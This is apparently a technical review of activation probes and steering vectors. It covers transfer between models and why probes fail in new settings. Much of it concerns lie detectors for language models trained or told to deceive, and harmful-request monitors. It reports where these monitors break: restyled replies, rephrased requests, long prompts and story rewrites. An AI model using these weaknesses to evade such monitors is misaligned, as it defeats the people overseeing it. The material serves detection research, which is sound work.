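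By the derivation above, however, this method follows the probe rule. An unembedding vector scores activations, as a probe does, so a map that preserves those scores should approximate *N*ᵀ rather than *M*. The method still works for steering vectors, which suggests that the map between these models is close to a rotation, for which the two rules agree. The same may not be true of other models. Lee and colleagues compared how similar pairs of tokens are within each model and found that these similarities correlated strongly between most models within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, but much less within the Gemma 2 family. Anyone considering this method can run the same check first.

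### Combining several layers

Pairing one source layer with one target layer assumes that both models do the same work at the same depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network to learn the correspondence between layers. For each target layer, it uses the current prompt to compute a weight for every source layer, takes the weighted average of their activations, and passes the result through a projection and a small nonlinear network. The weights form a table that shows which source layers correspond to each target layer.

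One study fitted maps between all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about 1,000 conversations. Each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers, and deeper target layers generally used deeper source layers. For models of similar size, the maps scored 0.83 on a nearest-neighbour retrieval test, compared with 0.73 when the same network was restricted to layer pairs at equal relative depth. Allowing only one source layer for each target layer worsened every retrieval measure.

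With a nonlinear map *F*, a steering vector **v** no longer has a single counterpart in the other model, because the effect of adding it, *F*(**h** + **v**) − *F*(**h**), depends on the activation **h**. Sudakov and colleagues avoid this problem by mapping the activations of the model being run into the space of the model that the probe or steering vector came from. They report that a hallucination probe and a steering intervention transferred better this way than with the other methods they tried.

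Oozeer and colleagues also used a nonlinear map in 2025. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer's group mainly used an autoencoder trained on the same data that produced the steering vectors, and that their results with linear maps were mixed or negative. This overlap in data raises the same concern as Huang and colleagues' first experiment.

### Reading and steering across three model families

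Most of the studies above test only reading or only steering, or test the two on different models. Sadeghi and Becker tested both between the same three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, for a total of twelve combinations of concept, source and target. They fitted ridge maps on neutral text that contained no examples of either concept.

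For reading, they transferred a covariance-adjusted probe and computed the normalised transfer score against the target model's own probe. For steering, they transferred the plain difference of means and divided its effect by that of the target model's own difference of means. They matched the vectors' side effects on neutral sentences, as in their comparison of directions within one model.

| Source → target | Truth, reading | Truth, steering | Sentiment, reading | Sentiment, steering |
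| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Reading kept a larger share than steering in 11 of the 12 combinations. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a ratio of at least 0.8 strong sharing and a ratio below 0.5 weak sharing. By these criteria, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma was shared for reading but not for steering, and sentiment was shared for both uses from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. The other nine combinations were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the difference between reading and steering as a tendency in these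 three models.

Part of the difference between reading and steering comes from how they are measured. The target probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and that close to the maximum of 1, a large loss of separation between the classes changes AUROC very little. A probe whose AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.91 has lost a third of the gap between the classes but keeps 86% of its above-chance AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker compared gaps instead of AUROCs, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the gap, and reading beat steering in 9 of 12 combinations, down from 11. Reading still beat steering in all six combinations for truthfulness.

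The main comparison also uses one vector for reading and another for steering. With the same intermediate vector for both, reading still kept about 80–100% and sentiment steering kept 63–85%. Truthfulness steering kept close to 100% in three pairs of models but only 40–50% in the other three. How well steering transfers therefore depends on the vector as well as the models.

The difference between transferred probes and transferred steering vectors was clearer for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" from 4,000 factual questions, sorted by whether the model answered correctly in any of six attempts. Adding the direction made models more likely to say that they did not know. The transferred probes kept 89–96% of the above-chance AUROC. On answers the model was unsure of, the transferred steering vectors had 30–79% of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

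Reading plausibly transfers more easily because a transferred probe works if the target's activations predict a single number, the source probe's score. A transferred steering vector has to move the features that the target uses to choose its output, and any part of the vector that the map gets wrong adds side effects without strengthening the intended effect. The maps predicted 48–70% of the variation in the target's activations on new neutral text but only 13–47% on the concept examples, so a better map may remove some of the loss in steering.

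The twelve combinations are also not independent tests, because they involve only three models. A peculiarity of Gemma, for example, affects eight of them.

### What happens under the wrong rule

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred each vector with the rule meant for the other role. Probes moved with the forward map had ratios of 0.62 to 0.87 between Llama and Qwen and from Gemma to either, but every probe moved into Gemma had a ratio between −0.10 and 0.17. Steering vectors moved with the probe rule did worse than those moved with the correct rule in all twelve combinations, and those from Gemma had almost no effect (−0.13 to 0.07, compared with 0.62 to 0.81).

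The error shows up with Gemma because its difference of means includes large components unrelated to the concept. This vector separated true from false statements in Gemma itself with an AUROC of only 0.60, although adding it still made Gemma more truthful. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred the vector to the other two models, it was equally poor as a probe but steered them well. A user who tested the wrong rule only between Llama and Qwen might not notice the mistake.

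The Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect, transferred probes about as well as ridge regression in ten combinations, with ratios of 0.80 to 0.95. It did worse only when transferring sentiment probes into Gemma, with ratios of 0.57 and 0.76, compared with 0.86 and 0.91 for ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker did not use the Procrustes map for steering.

### Does successful transfer prove shared concepts?

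Researchers often take successful transfer as evidence that models converge on the same representations. Huang and colleagues connect their results to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks trained on different data, and even different media such as text and images, are moving toward a common statistical model of reality.

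Bello and colleagues propose a narrower version for models with the same tokenizer and similar training data. Suppose both models compute the same feature strengths **f** for a text but encode them with different matrices, so that **h**_A = *P*_A**f** and **h**_B = *P*_B**f** apart from an offset. If *P*_A preserves every feature, inverting it recovers **f**, and multiplying **f** by *P*_B gives the second model's activation, so the map between the models is linear. If the source model is too small to keep every feature separate, the map cannot recover the lost information.

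Their direct evidence for this picture is weak. They took the 16,384 feature vectors in a sparse autoencoder for the 2B Gemma model and predicted them linearly from the 16,384 in one for the 9B model, row by row. The remaining error was about 114, which they considered small because random matrices gave much larger errors. But if each feature vector has length 1, as is usual, predicting zero everywhere would give an error of √16,384 = 128. A regression on 3,584 unrelated variables would reduce this by chance to

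128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

The reported error is no better than that, which is unsurprising. The two autoencoders learned their features separately, so there is no reason to expect feature 500 in one to match feature 500 in the other. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger.

Transfer experiments can provide better evidence, but how much better depends on what the map could have supplied on its own. A map fitted on labelled concept examples can reconstruct the target's own vector even if the source vector contributes nothing, as shown above, but a map fitted on neutral text cannot, because that text doesn't mark which examples are positive. Sadeghi and Becker's results with the Procrustes map also count against the idea that the successful reading comes from the map's flexibility, since a rotation has much less freedom to produce a spurious match.

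Even a neutral map, once fitted, sends most vectors toward the limited number of dimensions along which the target model mainly varies. To measure this, Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the concept labels in the source model, computed a meaningless difference of means, and mapped it into the target. In the least favourable combination, the top 5% of these vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.66 with the target's real difference of means. A cosine of 0.6 between a mapped vector and the target's own can therefore arise without any shared concept. The real vectors exceeded this baseline in 10 of 12 combinations, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.81. The exceptions were the two sentiment vectors mapped into Gemma, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02. These still had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, so a low cosine does not prove that the transfer failed.

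Steering ratios also need a random-vector baseline. In the experiment on unknown answers, Gemma's own vector raised abstention on uncertain errors by 18 percentage points, and a random vector raised it by 1. The corresponding increases were 44 and 7 points in Llama, and 30 and 9 in Qwen. A transferred vector with a steering ratio of 0.30 would therefore do no better than a random vector in Qwen, but clearly better than one in Gemma.

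Reading a concept with a transferred probe supports the weakest conclusion. If the probe works, the target's activations contain linear information that predicts the source's score, but the target may never use that information. The information may also be superficial. For example, word choice alone is a good clue to whether a review is positive, so any model whose activations encode the words might pass the test. A useful control would replace the target with an untrained network of the same size, or with simple word counts, and fit the map in the same way. Any transfer that still occurs does not require the target to have learned the concept. Successful steering is stronger evidence, provided that random vectors and vectors for other concepts do not produce the same response, because the target must respond to the vector in the intended way.

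These results support a limited form of the convergence hypothesis, in which models of similar size and training represent some concepts in ways that a linear map can partly match. They do not show that this would hold between models trained on very different data.

### Models trained on different languages

None of these studies maps between two monolingual models trained on different languages. The same method could apply, but the models cannot process the same text, so the user would have to pair each sentence with its translation. The map would then have to account for every difference between the sentences as well as the difference between the models. Translations differ in word order and length, so the user could rarely match activations word by word and would instead have to use those at the end of each sentence or an average over all its tokens.

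Lee and colleagues cite a 2013 precedent in which Mikolov and colleagues fitted linear maps between English and Spanish word embeddings. Those maps match single words, whereas a concept direction for truth or refusal depends on whole sentences. Czech and Latvian vectors also transferred poorly between two closely related Gemma models, which is another reason for caution, since a map can fail on text unlike the text it was fitted on. A shuffled control, in which the map is fitted on mismatched sentences, would be especially useful here. If that map works almost as well as one fitted on real translations, the apparent transfer comes from the general shape of the target model's activations.

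### Mapping or extracting again

A user who has the original stimulus set and can run the target model should usually extract a new direction from that model. A difference of means needs only a few hundred examples. Sadeghi and Becker needed to run 12,800 texts through both models to fit a map between them, and the map still lost part of the signal.

Mapping makes more sense when the examples are unavailable, for instance because a developer released only the vector. It can also help if the target model rarely shows the behaviour or if its own vector works badly, as with French in Gemma-2-9B. A map fitted once on neutral text can transfer any number of directions, which saves work when there are many to move.

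The neutral text should resemble the text on which the direction will be used, including its languages and any chat template. A transferred probe needs a small labelled test set in the target model. It also needs a new threshold, because a map fitted with a penalty tends to shrink the differences between scores. A transferred steering vector needs its strength set again, because the same vector length can be small relative to one model's activations and large relative to another's. Sadeghi and Becker found a typical activation length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma.

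## Finding out why reading accuracy collapsed

A direction that read a concept well in its source may lose accuracy in the target because the threshold no longer fits, because the direction tracks a feature that merely accompanied the concept in the source, or because the activations at the chosen layer and token do not contain the concept. To help separate these causes, one can measure the direction's AUROC in the target and the AUROC of a probe trained on labelled target examples at the same layer and token. Researchers have investigated several collapses beyond these two measurements, mostly in trained probes rather than contrastive averages.

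### A change of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained logistic regression probes to detect deception in four Gemma 3 models. The models answered factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and one for deliberately false ones. Kumar then tested the probes on replies written in eight styles, such as pirate, formal and sarcastic.

| Model | AUROC, plain style | Average AUROC, eight styles |
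| --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

From 4B upward, the probes seemed to become less robust as model size increased. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, and that this overwrites the features the probes had learned.

To check whether the signal was still there, Kumar retrained the 4B and 27B probes on plain replies plus four of the styles, then tested them on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused both the collapse and the apparent disadvantage of larger models.

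But the training data explain only part of the recovery. For the retraining experiment, Kumar also switched from layer 27 to layer 34 in the 27B model. The table shows averages for the same four test styles.

| Model | First experiment, plain training | Second experiment, plain training | Second experiment, varied training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

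In the second experiment, the 27B probe already reached 0.921 without any varied training, so the added styles account for only 0.062 of the improvement. The new layer probably accounts for much of the rest, although the 4B figure also rose between experiments and Kumar does not explain why. The two models were about equal with plain training alone, which supports the conclusion that size was not the problem. It also means that it is worth comparing layers on restyled text before collecting new training data.

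Kumar also tested whether the probes detected lies or the instruction to lie. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction. The probes in the 4B and 27B models separated these examples from honest ones as well as they separated actual lies from honest ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. They therefore detected the instruction, and their recovery on new styles may only show that they can detect the instruction in more styles.

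A third test separates a badly chosen layer from a direction that doesn't transfer:

1. Score the target with the source probe at the source's best layer.
2. Score it with the same vector at the target's best layer.
3. Retrain the probe on the source examples at the target's best layer, then score the target again.

If the last step restores the AUROC, the layer was the problem. Kumar applied this test to transfer between three kinds of deception. Average AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.663 in the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 in the 27B model, so the layer did not seem to explain the failures. However, the size of the change is uncertain because the starting values don't match the averages in Kumar's transfer matrix (0.575 and 0.418), though they should.

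### When two labels coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make a truth probe score far below chance on a model that lies. Such a score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the paper's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

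| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest.

1. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical in every training example, so labelling the examples by either one produces the same probe.
2. Held-out ally conversations cannot show which of the two the probe tracks, because it would classify them correctly either way.
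3. In rival conversations, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. A probe that tracks the answer therefore ranks them in reverse.
4. The probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1 in rival conversations. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is also an answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994.

Jayabahu calls this problem perfect aliasing. Truth directions extracted only from affirmative statements have the same weakness when they meet negated ones.

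Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied in every rival conversation tested. Each prompt assigned random letters to the two possible answers, so a probe could not recover the bit from the letter the model was about to write. At the final layer, logistic regression probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 in rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same held-out activations.

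Reversing the first probe would also rank the rival conversations correctly, but it would get the ally conversations wrong. The second probe had to fit both. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user type can fit both, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and the opposite of that answer for rivals. The activations must therefore contain other information about the bit. But Jayabahu did not keep the second probe's results on held-out ally conversations, so the experiment does not confirm that one direction works for both. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples as the first.

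The bit was written in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy rather than something the model had worked out. In a follow-up, Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The accuracy of the probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But in a repeat of the follow-up, Gemma lied in only 55% of rival conversations, so Jayabahu did not reproduce the original result with an inferred bit.

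Retraining a probe for each new setting can also create an apparent collapse. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and trained a separate ally probe for each. In rival conversations, the AUROCs of these retrained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe from a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same versions. For one version, the retrained probe and the reference probe both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but in rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. If a retrained probe fails, scoring the reference probe on the same examples shows whether the problem is in the model's activations or in the retrained probe's direction.

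*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found that published detectors also confuse truth with compliance. In one test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer was in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so only the false answer followed the instruction. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier detectors had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39 on this test. These included a contrastive direction, Zou and colleagues' honesty vector, which scored 0.069. The remaining detector scored 0.956, but 0.000 on a test involving a persona's beliefs.

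A new probe, trained on data that included questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, scored 1.000 on the brackets test. But a probe can pass the known tests and still have other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, one earlier detector was nearly perfect on the tests for compliance, likelihood and persona belief, but scored 0.171 when both true and false answers followed a prompt to play someone who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther.

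### Lies without an instruction to lie

A lie detector can have a high AUROC and still fail on a small group of examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for logistic regression lie detectors in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the test lies were instructed. Only 271 of the 2,979 lies from the 8B model and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70B model were spontaneous, meaning that the model told them without being asked to deceive.

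When different kinds of lie are compared with the same truthful answers, the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. If a detector were perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones, it would therefore score about 0.95 on the 8B model's lies and 0.98 on the 70B model's. Hollinsworth and colleagues' detectors were often close to chance on the spontaneous lies. At the threshold used, they flagged only 9% of these lies in the 8B model and 2% in the 70B model.

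Hollinsworth and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because many of the missed lies were subtle. Some disclosed the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful answer did. In one example, both answers told a religious leader that explosives had passed through a shipping checkpoint, and the detector gave them nearly the same score. The labels therefore need checking by hand before anyone attributes the misses to the detector.

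A probe trained on spontaneous lies can show whether they leave a detectable signal. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* ran this test on Llama-3.1-70B, using logistic regression at layer 35.

| Training examples | Test examples | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed, reply tokens | Instructed, reply tokens | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, reply tokens | Instructed, reply tokens | 0.999 |
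| Spontaneous, reply tokens | Spontaneous, reply tokens | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, reply tokens | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.604 |

The probe easily detected spontaneous lies in the reply but could barely detect them before the reply began. A detector that reads this layer at the end of the prompt would therefore miss most of them, even if it had been trained on spontaneous lies. Tests on instructed lies may not reveal this problem, because the instruction to lie is already in the prompt. The probe's low score at the last prompt token also suggests that it was not simply recognising scenarios in which the model tends to lie.

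The instructed probe did much better here than in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test, but its 0.918 came from the best combination of token positions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same prompt, so the probe could not use differences between scenarios. A second classifier in the Llama-3.1-70B study was trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest replies. It recognised 99.5% of honest spontaneous replies but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

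The difference-of-means directions for instructed and spontaneous lies had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission across the reply, but at most 0.05 at the last prompt token. Comparing them only at that token would have missed their similarity across the reply.

Some failures to detect spontaneous lies may be fixable. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts and tested on models trained to pursue hidden goals. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for an earlier probe trained on prompted lies about where cities are. The new probe also read six layers and every token of the last exchange, while the earlier one read one token at one layer, so the training data may not explain the whole improvement.

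### Different lies on Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues introduced in 2025, groups lies by the model's reason for lying and the kind of belief the lie contradicts. *Beyond Liars' Bench* used four of the Liars' Bench datasets to test probes trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate collection in which models lie about facts in the system prompt. The table gives the probes' AUROCs in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and then 66% of the model's depth.

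| Lie | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Trained on the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresents itself, for example as human | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

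The transferred probes were near chance on denials about gender but clearly inverted on denials about hazardous knowledge. On wrong answers to hazardous questions, they were somewhat better than chance at the earlier layer and inverted at the later one. Averaging all these failures would give a score near 0.5.

The target-trained probes had an advantage because they read a follow-up question asking whether the last reply was deceptive, while the other two methods read the reply itself. But a transferred probe that read the same question still scored only 0.12 to 0.43 on the two datasets of denials, so the choice of token does not explain those failures.

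*Beyond Liars' Bench* concludes that the model represents a fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial of hazardous knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that the transferred probe responds to wording. Al Zami and colleagues found that, with Llama's replies, a detector can score well on this dataset just by flagging denials of knowledge. A probe that scored denials as honest would therefore give inverted results. Repeating their comparison of identically worded denials would help to distinguish the two explanations.

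### Trigger words and instruction patterns

Detectors of harmful requests can fail because they rely on how a request is phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines, another kind of classifier, on the last token's activation in the last layer. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. The table shows the percentage of prompts the classifiers flagged in new datasets. HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests, and Dolly contains harmless ones.

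| Model | Harmful training examples | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |

These results use a fixed threshold, so a shift in scores could explain low detection rates considered alone. A shift does not explain the last row, where the classifier flagged 10% of harmless prompts but almost no harmful ones. This may be because the harmful training examples were mostly questions, whereas HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, like the harmless examples from Alpaca. Reporting AUROC on harmful and harmless prompts together would show how well the classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

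To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues ran a sequence of tests:

- **A word-based baseline.** A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on held-out examples from the training datasets. Words alone were therefore nearly enough to separate the classes, although this does not prove that the probes used them.
- **Harmless content in the same structure.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful terms in each request, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes still flagged 63–92% of the resulting harmless prompts.
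- **A new structure for the same content.** GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the AdvBench prompts rose from 20.6% to 96.0%.
- **Threatening words in harmless requests.** The probes flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

The second and third tests are good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, but the substituted prompts were sometimes odd. Paraphrasing may have made them more natural as well as changing their structure, so the gain may not come from the new structure alone.

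Changing the layer did not solve the problem. Probes in the first, middle and last layers of three models caught only 23–46% of AdvBench prompts. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5–100% of prompts correctly. The models could recognise harm, but a linear probe might still have been unable to read it from the last token of the original prompt. Training a probe on both the harmful requests and their harmless versions, then testing it on new pairs, would show whether a probe can do this.

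### Choosing the next test

The table applies when there are enough held-out examples to distinguish an inverted AUROC from chance.

| Result in the target | Likely cause | Next test | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC well below 0.5 | The concept coincided with another feature in the source, and the two are opposed in the target | Score examples that separate the two, such as true answers that break an instruction | Add such examples and extract the direction again |
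| AUROC near 0.5, but a target-trained probe works | The direction misses the target's signal, or opposite results in different groups cancel out | Calculate AUROC for each group, and retest the target-trained probe with wording held constant | Extract the direction again with examples from the target |
| AUROC near 0.5 for both | The layer or token is wrong, the labels are faulty, or a linear probe cannot read the concept | Check some labels by hand, compare layers and tokens, and ask the model directly | Move the reading position, correct the labels or use another method |
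| High AUROC, low accuracy | The scores have shifted or changed scale | Compare the score distributions in the source and target | Reset the threshold and measure false alarms |

Reversing the sign of an inverted direction is safe only if the relationship is reversed throughout the target. In Jayabahu's game, a probe that tracks the prescribed answer has an AUROC of 1 with allies, 0 with rivals and 0.5 on an equal mixture. Reversing the probe leaves the mixture at 0.5. The same problem arises in dialogues where the direction flips only on the topic under discussion. An AUROC near 0.5 on a single group, such as sycophantic lies, is better evidence that the direction has missed the signal than the same score on a mixture.

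In the last row, resetting the threshold may still leave too many errors if the two groups' scores overlap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues moved a detector for Llama 8B from MASK, a dataset of lies told under pressure, to DolusChat, a threshold meant to catch 99% of lies flagged about half of the truthful answers. If each group's scores were normally distributed with the same spread, those rates would imply an AUROC of 0.95. Lowering the detection rate to 90% would then reduce false alarms to about 15% of truthful answers.

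## Extracting a direction that holds more widely

When a direction fails in a new setting, the easiest repair is to reset the threshold. The next easiest are to change how token scores are combined and to add more varied examples. If these fail, a developer can separate what the settings share from what is specific to each, use several dimensions, or extract a separate direction for each setting. Every repair except resetting the threshold can make the direction less accurate in its original setting or weaker for steering, and none is guaranteed to work on a kind of shift that the examples did not include.

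### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold requires only target text that is known to be negative. In one test in *Beyond AUROC*, a logistic regression probe in Llama-2-7B-chat flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users, although its threshold had been set on a curated collection to flag 5% of harmless prompts. Setting thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms closer to the intended rate, but detectors then missed many attacks of certain types, sometimes despite a high AUROC.

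Lowering the detection threshold can also recover missed detections. When Fomin lowered the threshold for malicious prompts from a predicted probability of 0.5 to 0.01, F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.793 to 0.848 on datasets left out of training. Fomin chose this threshold using the test results, so the gain is an upper limit.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of fake-news classifiers, warns that a real deployment may lack the data needed to recalibrate. On new topics, one classifier's precision, the share of its positive labels that were correct, fell from 99% to 70%. Most of the drop came from its false-alarm rate, which rose from roughly 0.6% to 5.5%. The share of articles that were actually positive also fell, from 46% to 12%, but this alone would have lowered precision only to about 96%.

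### Scoring long inputs

Sometimes the direction still detects the concept, but the method of combining token scores hides it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this problem in probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens that contained a harmful request alongside large amounts of code.

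Their simplest probe scores every token along one vector and averages the scores. If 100 tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 0.001 in a prompt of a million. Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
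| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 |

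The two linear probes were trained the same way and differ mainly in how they combine token scores. The vector could therefore still detect attacks in long prompts. But taking the highest score causes more false alarms, because a longer text offers more chances for one. If each 10-token window has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt with 100,000 separate windows has a 9.5% chance of triggering an alarm. The second linear probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, so its low miss rate on multi-turn attacks is less impressive than it looks.

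The attention probes pass each activation through a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token. Taking the highest average over any 10-token window fixed most of their errors on long prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. The same windows can be used with a single concept direction, but the error rates may not match because these probes are nonlinear.

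The 10-token-window probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. No classifier did best on every kind of shift. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires varied training data as well as a better design.

### Variety or volume

The classic evidence for using varied training data is *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first trained truth probes on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using LLaMA-2-7B-chat. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets from three other kinds. The table shows average accuracy; guessing would give 50%.

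| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | The same eight | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| The 41, plus other datasets from the test task | The same eight | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| All of these, plus the test dataset | The same eight | 79.1 | 71.6 |

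Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63–65% accuracy on the new tasks, so the probes beat this method only after training on a wide range of tasks. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks but depended little on the number of examples from each dataset. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so about 410 examples could replace nearly 33,000. The total number of labelled examples was higher, because Liu and colleagues also used 100 validation examples per dataset to choose which attention heads to read.

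The last two rows of the table show that adding the test dataset's own examples helped logistic regression much more than the difference of means, which cannot reweight features. The broadly trained probes carried over to a fine-tuned version of the model, where their accuracy rose to about 75%. However, they used combined outputs of attention heads as input, which gave at least 3 points more accuracy than the residual stream, and Liu and colleagues did not test steering.

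How much variety helps depends on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three concepts on conversations written by language models. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction following, these included unjustified refusals and answers that contradicted a supplied document.

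| Concept | AUROC from one kind to the others | Share of the gain without the target's kind | Mixed examples needed per example of the target's kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 95% | About 1 |
| Reply harmful to a person | 0.86 | 90% | About 2 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | About 67% | About 5 |

For all three concepts, probes needed only 7 to 11 examples of the target's own kind to reach half of their eventual improvement. The concepts differed in how well examples of one kind could substitute for examples of another. They ranked in the same order on examples from existing datasets, with AUROCs between kinds of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

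More examples could not make up for missing kinds of conversation. When the prompts to the generating models contained only a general description of instruction following, probes trained on 590 of the resulting examples averaged an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the test distributions. Checkervarty suggests listing the kinds of conversation that a concept covers, generating examples of each, and testing how well a probe trained on one kind works on the others. If it works poorly, the stimulus set needs examples of every kind.

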